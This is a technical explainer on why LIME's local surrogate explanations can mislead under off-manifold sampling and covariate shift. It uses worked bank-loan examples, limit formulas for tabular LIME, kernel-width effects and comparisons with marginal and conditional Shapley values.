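# Why local surrogate explanations such as LIME fail under covariate shift and off-manifold sampling

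## How LIME explains a prediction and where its samples come from

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It treats the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. To explain a prediction, LIME makes several thousand altered copies of the input, called perturbations, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results. This linear model is the local surrogate, and its coefficients are the explanation.

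*Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) illustrates LIME's procedure and its weak point with a hypothetical bank customer who is 24, has a high-school education, earns 800 and works 20 hours a week. The bank's model refuses the customer a loan. LIME returns scores of 0.9 for education, 0.3 for age, 0.2 for income and 0 for working hours, so lack of education appears to be the main reason. But one of the perturbed samples LIME used to compute these scores is a 24-year-old with a doctorate. Few such people exist, and the bank may never have lent to one.

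The model's output for this copy is extrapolation. The model was trained on past customers, whose education tended to rise with age, and their records don't determine the right output for a 24-year-old with a doctorate. One model might treat the copy like a forty-year-old academic and another like any other 24-year-old, and both could be equally accurate on real customers. If the output is a clear approval, the linear fit attributes the difference to education. The bank then cites education as a reason for the refusal, based on how the model handles a combination of age and education that hardly any customer will have. An applicant who responds by earning a doctorate will be about thirty at the next application, which is a different input from the one LIME tried.

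One odd copy among thousands would do little harm. The harm depends on how many odd copies there are, how much weight the fit gives them and how the model behaves on them.

LIME dates from 2016 and people still use it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) name it among the established ways of computing attributions, the numbers that represent each feature's share in a prediction, and call feature attribution one of the "dominant interfaces" between complex models and their users. The R version of the package, by Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, had a new build in May 2026. Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, has its own implementation, and InterpretML's *LimeTabular* wraps the original package. This upkeep suggests continuing demand but does not show how many people use LIME.

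### The algorithm of 2016

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted explanations that people without training in machine learning could read. A text classifier may represent each word with hundreds of abstract numbers that nobody can interpret, so LIME first translates the input into interpretable features, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the word *good* is present" or "this patch of the image is visible". The original input is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, and its interpretable version $x'$ is a string of $d'$ zeros and ones.

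LIME then picks some of the ones in $x'$ at random and switches the rest to zero. The result, $z'$, needs a translation back into an input $z$ of the kind that the black-box model accepts, for instance the same text without the deleted words. LIME queries the model for $f(z)$, stores the pair, and repeats. Each perturbation also receives a weight from a proximity kernel, a function that falls as the copy gets further from the original. Last comes the fit, in which LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that makes this total as small as possible:

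$$\sum_{i} \pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl[f(z_i) - g(z_i')\bigr]^2 \; + \; \Omega(g), \qquad g \in G .$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model; for a classifier, $f(z)$ is the probability of the class in question. $G$ is the set of permitted surrogates, and $g$ is one of them, in practice a linear function $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$ with a weight for each interpretable feature. The $i$-th perturbation in the collection $\mathcal{Z}$ has two forms, $z_i$ and $z_i'$. The kernel is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ measures distance and the width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The first part of the total is therefore a squared error that gives more weight to mismatches between the surrogate and the model close to $x$.

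The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes the surrogate's complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the explanation to at most $K$ features by setting the penalty to zero for a surrogate with at most $K$ non-zero weights and to infinity for any other. Finding an exact solution under this limit is intractable, so they select $K$ features with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the weights of those features by ordinary least squares.

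LIME's coefficients for the two-word review "not good" can be computed by hand. Suppose that a model puts the probability of a positive review at 0.1 for "not good", 0.9 for "good", 0.3 for "not" and 0.5 for an empty text. With equal weights on these four texts, the coefficient of a word is the average output with the word minus the average without it, which is −0.5 for "not" and 0.1 for "good". If the output for the empty text were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the coefficients would be −0.3 and 0.3. The attribution of "good" would triple, even though the model's output for every review that a person might write would stay the same.

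The objective does not prevent this. It sums only over the perturbations, so matching the model on an empty text improves the surrogate's fit, just as matching it on a real text does.

Fidelity, the usual check on the result, also depends on the inputs used. It measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the black-box model on a stated set of inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, which is agreement with the model near the explained input, and propose to estimate it on $\mathcal{Z}$. The software does so and returns an R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A high R² means that the surrogate matches the model closely on LIME's own perturbations. The match on real inputs near $x$ could be much worse, or better, without changing the score.

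LIME has other limits that changing the sampling would not fix. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an explanation built from visible and hidden image patches cannot show why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", and that a linear surrogate cannot be faithful where the model is highly nonlinear even close to $x$.

### How LIME draws its samples

The objective leaves open which perturbations end up in $\mathcal{Z}$. The answer differs by type of data.

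The 2016 paper covers text and images; the version for tables is part of the software. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes its default procedure in full. The user supplies reference data, often the model's training set, though any dataset with the same columns will do. LIME splits each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the reference data. To create a perturbation, it picks one of the four bins with equal probability, separately for each feature, and draws a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges. The interpretable feature is 1 if the value lands in the same bin as the explained input and 0 otherwise.

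An attribution from tabular LIME therefore applies to a range of feature values. *bLIMEy* (Sokol et al., 2019) gives an example with two features, the first split at 2 and 7 and the second at 0. For the point (4, 2), the first coefficient compares values between 2 and 7 with values outside that range, and the second compares values of at least 0 with negative ones.

In the bank example, suppose that the youngest quarter of customers are under 27 and that a doctorate falls in the top quarter for education. LIME draws the lowest age bin and the top education bin independently, each one time in four, so one perturbation in sixteen, or about 310 of the default 5,000, is a young person with an advanced education. This figure is the same whether the real share of such customers is one in sixteen or zero. Garreau and von Luxburg write that two features may be highly correlated in the reference data,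 and yet "there is no trace of it in the resulting sampling".

This defect is easy to overlook because only the combinations of values are wrong, and each column looks right on its own. The bins hold equal shares of the reference data and LIME draws them equally often, so a histogram of ages among the perturbations resembles one among customers.

With the default settings for tables, LIME's proximity kernel discounts even distant perturbations very little, so the fit is not very local. The weight of a perturbation is $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$, where $m$ is the number of features that fall outside the explained input's bins and $\nu$ is the kernel width. LIME's documentation gives the default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. A perturbation that differs from the applicant in every feature therefore keeps a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a copy in all the same bins,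 regardless of the number of columns. (Garreau and von Luxburg give the width as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which would make the weight 0.51.) The fit is even less local because near copies are scarce. With four features, one perturbation in 256 stays in all of the applicant's bins, or some 20 out of 5,000; with ten features, fewer than one in a million does.

Users can switch the bins off. LIME then samples each feature separately from a Gaussian with the reference data's standard deviation, centred on the feature's mean unless the user chooses to centre it on the explained input. If the bank's customers have a mean age of 41 and a standard deviation of 12, the ages of the 24-year-old's copies cluster around 41 by default, and about 3 per cent of the copies are under 18. Sokol and colleagues argue that this setting gives up much of LIME's locality, and that an earlier comparison which used it did not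 test LIME as its designers intended. The setting therefore affects how to interpret any reported failure of tabular LIME.

For categorical features, LIME draws each category as often as it occurs in the reference data. It again samples one column at a time, so a sampled customer can be both 24 years old and retired.

**Text.** *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how LIME samples from a text with $d$ distinct words. LIME draws a whole number between 1 and $d$, each equally likely, and deletes every occurrence of that many distinct words, chosen at random. From "the food was not good", it might produce the natural sentence "the food was good" or the ungrammatical "the was not". On average, it deletes slightly more than half of the distinct words. The kernel reduces the weights of altered copies more sharply than it does for tables: a copy missing half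 its distinct words has a weight of 0.50, and one missing three quarters has a weight of 0.14.

How much the fragments matter depends on the model. A model that only counts words ignores grammar, so it treats "the was not" as an ordinary short document. The fragment is a more unusual input for a model that reads words in order. For such models, the software has a setting that fills the gaps with an invented placeholder word. This preserves the positions of the remaining words but adds a word that may never have appeared in the model's training data.

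**Images.** LIME divides a picture into segments of similar colour, called superpixels, and makes copies with some of them blanked. According to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, each segment has an even chance of staying. By default, LIME fills a blanked segment with that segment's average colour, whereas the 2016 paper used grey. One copy of a lion photograph might lack the left eye, a piece of mane and most of the grass. With 72 segments, as in one of Garreau and Mardaoui's illustrations, nearly every copy has between a third and two thirds of the picture blanked, so the model hardly ever receives an image close to the original.

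The choice of filling also affects the explanation. A patch of even blue sky looks the same after LIME replaces it with its average colour, and Garreau and Mardaoui note that such a segment can therefore get an attribution near zero even if the model relies on it. A black filling has the opposite drawback, since the black pixels can themselves change the prediction. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels "dog". An explanation of a real dog photograph that relies on blacked-out copies may then reflect how the classifier handles black pixels more than how it recognises dogs.

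### The data manifold

The young doctor, the three-word fragment and the half-blanked lion all lie off the data manifold, which Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) describe precisely in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. They treat the $n$ features of a dataset as generated by a smaller number $d$ of hidden variables, plus noise. If the noise is small, a data point can move in only $d$ directions and still look like data. The features then satisfy $n - d$ equations of the form $\Psi_k(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0$, and the data manifold is the region where all the equations hold. One of their datasets records four weights and three lengths for many abalone, a kind of shellfish. The seven numbers rise and fall together, so their measurements occupy a thin sliver of the seven-dimensional space.

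An off-manifold point is an input that violates the equations, such as an abalone with the length of a large specimen and the weight of a small one. In practice the boundary is not sharp, because some combinations of values are impossible, such as a shell that weighs more than the whole animal, and others are only rare, such as a doctorate at 24. It makes sense to count any combination that real data never or almost never contain as off-manifold.

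The data do not constrain a model off the manifold, and Frye and colleagues base an argument about explanations on this. The equations that define the manifold equal zero on real data, so adding any of them to a model's inputs leaves every output on real data unchanged. Suppose all the bank's customers started work at 18, so that years of work always equal age minus 18. One model computes risk from age, and another computes it from years of work plus 18. The two models agree on every customer. LIME varies age and years of work separately, so it assigns the whole effect to age in the first model and to years of work in the second. An engineer who wants to know which column the model uses may find that useful, but a customer who wants to know how the bank treats people like them gets a different explanation from each model, even though both models treat every customer the same.

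Off-manifold samples can cause errors in an explanation, but whether they do depends on the model, and the errors are not necessarily large. SLDS LMU's *LIME and Sampling*, a chapter from a statistics group in Munich, warns that LIME's R package ignores combinations of features and may sample impossible points. It also reports that the group did not encounter untrustworthy explanations of this kind in its own work, because most of the models it used were regularised well enough to behave smoothly where data are sparse.

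### Two problems that are easy to confuse

Here $p(x)$ denotes the distribution of training inputs, $q(x)$ the distribution of inputs when the model is in use, and $r_x(z)$ the distribution from which LIME draws perturbations to explain the input $x$.

The sampling mismatch is the difference between $r_x$ and the distribution of real data. Some difference is intentional, since a local method should concentrate near $x$. The harmful part is the share of $r_x$ that falls where there is little or no real data. This mismatch exists even before any covariate shift, when $p$ and $q$ are identical and the reference data are the training set.

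Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ differ but the relation of outcome to input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Suppose the bank opens a branch beside a university. Its applicants become younger and better educated, but a person with given characteristics is as likely to repay as before. The black-box model may now err more often, because more of its inputs come from regions where it had little training data. LIME can describe such a model faithfully, and the fault then lies with the model. Covariate shift also affects tabular LIME directly, because its bins, means and variances still come from the old customers. "Young" continues to mean under 27 even if most new applicants are under 23. A new applicant may also lie outside the old range, a case that Garreau and von Luxburg's mathematical analysis leaves out. Text and image LIME use no reference data, so covariate shift affects them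 only through the black-box model.

A remedy for covariate shift may not fix off-manifold sampling, and vice versa. If a bank gives LIME new reference data every month, the bins will be up to date, but LIME will still combine them without accounting for correlations between features. If the bank builds a sampler that accurately models its 2020 customers, the samples will be realistic but will represent people who no longer apply. Covariate shift can even reduce off-manifold sampling, because a perturbation that was off the old manifold may lie on the new one. At the university branch, for example, a 24-year-old doctor is less unusual than in the old data.

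Two different problems are easy to confuse because they have similar names. In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019), Rahnama and Boström use "data shift" for the gap between LIME's perturbations and the training instances, which is a sampling mismatch. Ribeiro and colleagues use "dataset shift" for a difference between training and test data, and present LIME as a way to notice it, a claim their user experiments address. Practitioners can infer little about dataset shift from a result about data shift.

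### Shapley values

Much of the evidence on off-manifold sampling comes from a related method, the Shapley value, which originated in game theory as a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, it introduces the features one after another, notes how much each changes the output on arrival, and averages over all possible orders. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.3 with no feature known, 0.4 with age alone, 0.6 with education alone and 0.8 with both. Age adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.15; education gets 0.35, and the two sum to the full rise of 0.5. In general, for feature $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ features,

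$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. Models seldom accept half an input, so something has to fill the gaps. Marginal sampling, the usual way, takes the missing values from other records without regard to the known ones, and can give the 24-year-old someone else's doctorate. Conditional sampling takes values that normally accompany the known ones, which keeps to the manifold but requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two agree only if the features are independent. The link with LIME is close. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a weighted linear regression of LIME's form yields exactly the Shapley values, given a particular kernel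 and no complexity penalty. Their kernel gives most weight to copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features, where LIME's weight falls steadily with distance, and their method does without bins. An experiment that finds marginal Shapley values misled by spliced inputs is therefore good reason to suspect LIME of the same fault, but the size of the error need not carry over.

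## Mathematical results on what LIME's coefficients measure

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so two runs on the same input return slightly different coefficients. As the number of perturbations grows, the coefficients converge to fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for these values for the default version of tabular LIME. The formula depends only on the sampling distribution, the proximity kernel and the black-box model, so researchers can use it to calculate how much of an attribution comes from inputs that never occur in real data.

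### The coefficients with unlimited samples

The theorem assumes that the model's output is bounded, as any probability is, that the explained input lies inside the range of the bins, and that the fit has no penalty term. The last assumption does not match LIME's documented default, ridge regression, which adds a penalty that shrinks all coefficients towards zero. With thousands of perturbations, this penalty has little effect, because the total squared error grows with the number of perturbations while a penalty of fixed strength does not.

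Garreau and von Luxburg write the limit in a longer form, which is equivalent to a difference between two averages. For feature $j$,

$$\beta_j \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[f(z) \mid z'_j = 1\bigr] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[f(z) \mid z'_j = 0\bigr].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the kernel-weighted average over perturbed copies of the input, and the interpretable feature $z'_j$ is 1 if a copy's value for feature $j$ is in the same bin as the original value and 0 otherwise. The coefficient of age is therefore the model's average output on copies that stay in the applicant's age bin, minus its average output on copies that leave it.

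When age and education rise together in a dataset, a regression has to divide their joint effect between them. They don't rise together among LIME's perturbations, because LIME draws each feature separately. The kernel could reintroduce a dependence, but the default one does not, because its weight $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$ is a product of equal factors, one for each of the $m$ features that have left their bins. The features therefore remain independent after weighting, and each coefficient reduces to a plain comparison. For the same reason, dropping a feature to keep the explanation short does not change the coefficients of the remaining features, at least in the limit.

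The formula uses only each column's bin edges, means and standard deviations from the real data. So for a given model and applicant, the attributions are identical in two populations that differ only in how closely age and education are related.

Collecting more perturbations does not change this. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), an earlier analysis of a simplified version of LIME, bounds the random error by a quantity inversely proportional to the square root of the number of perturbations, so four times as many perturbations cut the bound in half. If a user runs LIME ten times with 5,000 perturbations and gets the same explanation each time, 5,000 were enough to make the random error small, but the explanation may still depend on off-manifold samples such as young doctors.

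Mardaoui and Garreau proved a similar result for text. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) applies it to a classifier built on attention, which lets a neural network give some words more influence than others. The limits it calculates closely match LIME's output with default settings.

### Additive and linear models

If a feature has no effect on the model's output, the average output is the same on both sides of the comparison, and the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg prove this for any function that depends on only some of its inputs. Off-manifold sampling therefore cannot produce a nonzero coefficient for a feature that has no effect on the model's output anywhere, apart from random error in a finite sample.

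The next simplest case is an additive model, whose output is a sum $f(x) = \sum_k f_k(x_k)$ with a separate term for each feature. A points-based credit score is an example. To find the coefficient of feature $j$, compare the two averages term by term. Every term $f_k$ with $k \neq j$ has the same average whether or not feature $j$ has left its bin, because the features are independent, so it cancels. Only $f_j$ remains. The four bins are equally likely, and the kernel gives the three outside bins the same factor, which also cancels. Writing $m_j(b)$ for the average of $f_j$ over LIME's draws from bin $b$, and $b^*$ for the explained input's own bin,

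$$\beta_j \;=\; m_j(b^*) \;-\; \frac{1}{3}\sum_{b \neq b^*} m_j(b).$$

This is the model's mean in the input's own bin minus its mean over the other bins. It does not depend on the kernel width or on the other features. If the bank used a points-based score, the 24-year-old with a doctorate would not distort LIME's explanation of that score, because a given level of education earns the same points at every age.

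For a linear model, $f_j(x_j) = a_j x_j$, and LIME's coefficient is $a_j$ times the feature's mean in the input's own bin minus its mean over the other three bins. LIME's coefficients are thus proportional to the model's own, but the factor depends on which bin the input falls in. For a bell-shaped feature, this difference in means is about 1.7 standard deviations in the top quarter and about 0.4 in the third quarter. Two features with equal spread and equal weight in the model can therefore get attributions that differ by a factor of four because the applicant is in the top quarter for one and the third quarter for the other. These attributions may suit a user who wants to know what sets this applicant apart, but they would mislead one who reads them as the model's sensitivities.

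The gap can also be zero. Suppose customers' incomes average 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 3,000 in the four bins. The first, second and fourth bins together have a mean of 1,500, the same as the third, so every customer in the third bin gets an income attribution of zero, however heavily the model relies on income. Garreau and von Luxburg note that this cancellation can occur for linear models.

The bins cause it. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME without bins recovers the true coefficients of a linear model in the limit, for independent, normally distributed features. Independence simplifies the proof, but the idea doesn't require it. A linear surrogate can match a linear model exactly on every perturbation, realistic or not, so the choice of perturbations doesn't distort the coefficients as long as the perturbations vary in every direction.

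*Explaining the Explainer* covers an intermediate case that keeps the bins but measures distance between the actual values, so the kernel can weight two perturbations from the same bin differently. The test model was $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight further features that had no effect on its output. Over 20 runs of 10,000 perturbations each, at a kernel width of 1, the coefficients centred on 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and zero for the rest. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation, although the model still depended on it as strongly as before. The default software measures distance by counting bins. In that case, the additive formula shows that the coefficients for a linear model do not depend on the kernel width, so changing the width cannot make a feature disappear.

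### Trees

A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer is over 29, to divide the input space into boxes, and it gives every input in a box the same output. Garreau and von Luxburg applied their formula to trees and found that some attributions were artefacts of how the tree's boxes line up with LIME's bins.

A decision tree with a single split can produce such an artefact. Suppose the bank approves everyone over 29 and refuses everyone else. LIME's youngest age bin ends at 27, and the next runs from 27 to 38. Suppose also that four in five of the ages LIME samples from this second bin are above 29. The model's mean output is then 0.8 in the second bin and 0, 1 and 1 in the other three, which average 0.67. The bank refuses a 28-year-old customer solely because of age, yet LIME gives age an attribution of $0.8 - 0.67 = 0.13$, a small push *towards* approval.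 A 35-year-old customer, whom the bank approves, is in the same bin and gets the same attribution.

The surrogate's prediction is just as far off. At the explained input it returns 0.8, the average over the bin, while the model returns 0. The example has only one feature, so every perturbation is a plausible age and none lies meaningfully off the manifold. Anyone who finds tabular LIME giving wrong answers on a tree or random forest therefore needs to rule out binning as the cause before blaming unrealistic feature combinations.

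### How the kernel width changes a coefficient

Unrealistic combinations begin to matter when features interact, that is, when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Take a model that uses two features. Let $D_{\text{in}}$ be the comparison for feature 1 (own bin against the other bins) among perturbations that keep feature 2 in its own bin, and $D_{\text{out}}$ the same comparison among those that don't. The limit formula becomes

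$$\beta_1 = s\,D_{\text{in}} + (1-s)\,D_{\text{out}}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-1/2\nu^2}} .$$

The share $s$ falls from 1 for an extremely narrow kernel to a quarter for an extremely wide one. With an extremely wide kernel, LIME weights all copies equally, however closely they resemble the applicant.

Where the default falls depends on the width $\nu$, for which sources give three different formulas. For $d$ columns, the documentation gives $0.75\sqrt{d}$, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives $\sqrt{0.75d}$, and *Explaining the Explainer* gives $0.75d$. Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of the file that performs the calculation, agrees with the documentation. The three widths give similar values of $s$. With ten columns, $s$ is 27 per cent under the code's width, 26 per cent under $\sqrt{0.75d}$ and 25 per cent under $0.75d$. With two columns, the values are 34, 32 and 29 per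 cent. Under all three widths, most of the coefficient comes from perturbations that differ from the applicant in the other feature.

This can reverse a coefficient's sign. The bank's applicant is 24 and works 20 hours a week. Suppose that the model uses only age and hours, and that being in the lowest bin for hours raises the probability of approval by 0.2 for people in the applicant's age bin, who may be studying, and lowers it by 0.2 for everyone else. At the default width for two columns, which is 1.06, the coefficient is $0.34 \times 0.2 - 0.66 \times 0.2 \approx -0.06$. LIME's explanation would then show short hours counting against the applicant, although in the model they raise the probability of approval for someone of that age. At a width of 0.5 the coefficient would be 0.08, and at about 0.67 it would be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that changing the width can change a coefficient's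 sign in this way, and give their own example.

The default width grows with the number of columns, so columns that the model ignores affect the other columns' coefficients. If the bank's table had eight more such columns, their coefficients would be zero, as the theorem requires, but the coefficient for hours would move from −0.06 to −0.09.

A narrower kernel would help in this example, where the short-hours student and the full-time 24-year-old are both ordinary people. But it gives more weight to copies that change only one feature, and some of those are unusual, such as the 24-year-old with a doctorate.

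### Two features that always agree

The smallest case in which the data don't fully determine the model's behaviour has two binary features that are always equal. One might record whether a customer has a salaried job and the other whether the customer pays into a workplace pension, in a country where all salaried workers do and nobody else does. The real inputs are (1,1) and (0,0), which are equally common. The model outputs 1 on (1,1), 0 on (0,0), $a$ on (1,0) (a salary without a pension) and $b$ on (0,1) (a pension without a salary). No customer has either of the last two combinations, so the training data don't constrain $a$ or $b$.

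LIME is to explain the output for (1,1). It draws the two features separately, so the four combinations each make up a quarter of the perturbations, and half of the perturbations are impossible customers. With equal weights, the limit formula gives the first feature the average output where it is 1 minus the average where it is 0:

$$\beta_1 = \frac{1 + a}{2} - \frac{b + 0}{2} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{1 + b - a}{2} .$$

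The two coefficients always add up to 1, the difference between the model's outputs on real customers. The split between them depends only on $a$ and $b$.

Equal weights are not essential to this conclusion. Write the surrogate as

$$g = c + \frac{\beta_1 + \beta_2}{2}\,(z_1 + z_2) + \frac{\beta_1 - \beta_2}{2}\,(z_1 - z_2).$$

The difference $z_1 - z_2$ is 0 on both real inputs, 1 on (1,0) and −1 on (0,1). The rest of the surrogate takes the same value on the two impossible inputs. If the kernel gives those two inputs equal weight, the best value for the last coefficient is half the difference between the model's outputs on them, whatever weight the real inputs have. Hence $\beta_1 - \beta_2 = a - b$ under every kernel that treats the two features alike, so the model's behaviour on real customers does not affect which feature LIME ranks higher.

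Setting $a$ and $b$ to 0 or 1 gives four models. The last three columns give the coefficients of the first and second features with equal weights, with the default kernel for two features, and in the limit of a very narrow kernel.

| Model | Output on (1,0) | Output on (0,1) | Equal weights | Default kernel | Very narrow kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
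| Second feature only | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Both required (AND) | 0 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.61, 0.61) | (1, 1) |
| Either suffices (OR) | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.39, 0.39) | (0, 0) |

All four models approve every salaried customer and refuse all others, so no test on real customers, however large, could distinguish them. Yet LIME attributes the decision entirely to the pension in one row and not at all in another.

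Narrowing the kernel makes the problem in this example worse. The coefficients approach $1 - b$ and $1 - a$, because only the original and the two impossible copies that change a single feature still affect the fit. The real customer (0,0), who differs in both features, no longer has any influence. For the OR model, LIME then attributes nothing to either feature. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes what happens with very wide and very narrow kernels for any number of features, using the kernel that compares inputs by how many features they keep. With a very wide kernel, LIME's coefficients are Banzhaf values, which average a feature's added contribution over all subsets of the other features with equal weight. As the kernel narrows, they approach the change in output from removing one feature alone. The paper gives numerical evidence for this second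 limit but no proof.

The surrogate's R² can't be used to detect this problem either. The linear fit is perfect (R² = 1) for the first two models, even though their explanations contradict each other. For AND and OR with equal weights, R² is 0.67.

If LIME instead sampled only real customers, every sample would be (1,1) or (0,0), and any two coefficients that add up to 1 would fit the data exactly. Under ridge regression, the penalty would then split the credit equally between the two features. The explanation would no longer depend on $a$ and $b$, but the equal split would come from the penalty rather than from any evidence about the model.

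### Models that agree on all the data

On real data, the two features satisfy $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, so adding or subtracting multiples of $x_1 - x_2$ doesn't change a model's output there. Each of the four models can be turned into the others this way. Subtracting $x_1 - x_2$ from the model $x_1$ gives $x_2$. Because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, subtracting $x_1(x_1 - x_2)$ from $x_1$ gives $x_1x_2$, which is AND, and subtracting $x_2(x_1 - x_2)$ from $x_1$ gives $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, which is OR.

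This is a small instance of an argument that Frye and colleagues base on the equations of the data manifold. With $n$ features and $d$ hidden variables, there are $n - d$ equations, and each can be added to any of the $n$ inputs. Each model therefore belongs to an $n(n-d)$-dimensional family whose members give the same output on the data. If seven body measurements all follow from an animal's size, there are $7 \times 6 = 42$ independent ways to alter the model without changing its output for any real animal.

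The alterations can be arbitrarily large, and LIME's coefficients change with them. LIME's fit is linear in the model's outputs if it uses the same features each time, so the coefficients of a sum of two functions are the sums of their coefficients. Adding $10(x_1 - x_2)$ to the salary-only model does not change its outputs on real data, but it changes the attributions from (1, 0) to (11, −10), so a pension appears to count heavily against the customer. The coefficients cannot change this much if the model outputs probabilities, because $a$ and $b$ must then lie between 0 and 1, which with equal weights keeps both coefficients between 0 and 1 as well. Models that predict prices, doses or unbounded scores have no such limit.

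Features in real data rarely satisfy an exact equation, but the argument still holds when a few cases break it. If one customer in a hundred had a salary without a pension or the reverse, the four models would still agree on 99 per cent of customers. The data would then contain some evidence about $a$ and $b$, but whether a model learned from it would depend on how much weight training gave to those few cases.

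Frye and colleagues apply this to a sensitive attribute. Suppose that the other columns in a dataset determine a person's sex almost exactly. A modeller can replace sex, wherever the model uses it, with a formula based on those columns. The new model does not use the sex column, but it makes the same decisions and is just as biased. Marginal Shapley values for sex fall to zero, and so would LIME's coefficient, by the theorem on unused features.

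They tested the idea on census records with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than \$50,000. They then trained the network further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 per cent of the records. Averaged over the dataset, the marginal Shapley value for sex dropped to zero, while the conditional one stayed close to its value for the original network. The experiment used Shapley values, but LIME also gives a column zero attribution when the output no longer varies with it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, also found that LIME's explanations of a heavily biased classifier can fail to reveal the bias.

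Conditional Shapley values avoid this problem because they evaluate the model only on the data manifold. For the customer with a salary and a pension, they give each feature 0.25 under all four models in the table. Whether this is an improvement is debatable, because the salary-only model ignores the pension column, which still gets half the credit. Frye and colleagues interpret conditional values as measuring the information a feature carries. They show that if a model's probabilities match the true ones, its conditional Shapley values depend only on how well each set of features predicts the outcome in the data. Using a survey of drug use, they trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. The conditional values for this one forest agreed with values they obtained by training a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets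 of the answers and comparing accuracies. This agreement is reassuring for someone studying drug use, but less clearly useful to someone who needs to know how one particular forest works.

### A correct description of the function

In the two-feature example, LIME correctly describes the function it queries. The salary-only model responds to the first column and ignores the second, as the coefficients (1, 0) indicate. Sarpong and Commey list a standard requirement for attributions that models with the same output on every input should get the same attributions. LIME meets this requirement here. The four models differ on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its coefficients reflect the difference, though they cannot distinguish AND from OR when the weights are equal.

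As with age and years of work, whether the result harms anyone depends on what the user wanted to know. An engineer who plans to delete the pension column, or who worries that the pension feed might fail and fill with zeros, needs $f(1,0)$ because the model would then receive that input, even though no customer's actual circumstances will ever match it. Mathematics cannot determine which question an attribution should answer, because that depends largely on which inputs can vary separately in the world.

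The formulas also leave $a$ and $b$ unspecified. The training method determines them, since the data contain no examples of (1,0) or (0,1). Linear regression with a ridge penalty spreads the weight over both columns, so the output on either impossible input is about halfway between refusal and approval, and LIME reports roughly equal attributions. A decision tree can separate the two kinds of customer by splitting on a single column. Both columns work equally well, so a tie-break picks one, and LIME reports (1, 0) or (0, 1) accordingly. Two analysts using the same data and software but different random seeds could therefore give customers opposite explanations for identical decisions.

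Evidence from trained models is consistent with this. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared attributions across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictive behaviour can get substantially different attributions. Attributions agreed strongly between models of the same type, but much less between models of different types, such as a tree-based model and a linear one, even when they were trained on the same data. Trees and linear models extrapolate differently, so off-manifold behaviour is a plausible cause. However, two models can also reach the same predictions through different behaviour on ordinary inputs, and counting matching predictions does not distinguish between these causes.

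Even with realistic sampling, an attribution could still fail to reflect how the model behaves near the explained input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows this for Shapley values, using examples with a single feature between −1 and 1, so that no unrealistic combination of features can arise. Some of its models are identical near the explained input, 0.1, but get Shapley values of 0 and 1, while others behave quite differently and get the same value. By the same construction, a model whose output rises with a feature near the explained input can receive the same attribution as one whose output falls, so the attribution doesn't help a person decide whether to raise or lower the feature. Tabular LIME can have the same problem because its coefficient for an additive model compares averages over whole bins. If two models make the same predictions for customers aged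 23 to 25 and differ only for sixty-year-olds, LIME can still give a 24-year-old different attributions for age, even when every perturbation is a realistic customer.

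## Causal arguments about which inputs may be varied separately

Whether an explanation should vary a customer's education while holding age fixed is partly a causal question. Most researchers who have debated it use causal graphs and interventions. A causal graph uses arrows to show which variables directly influence which others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, which removes the arrows leading into it. The researchers disagree about whether an explanation should consider the causes that operate in the customer's life or only how the values entered in a form affect a program's output.

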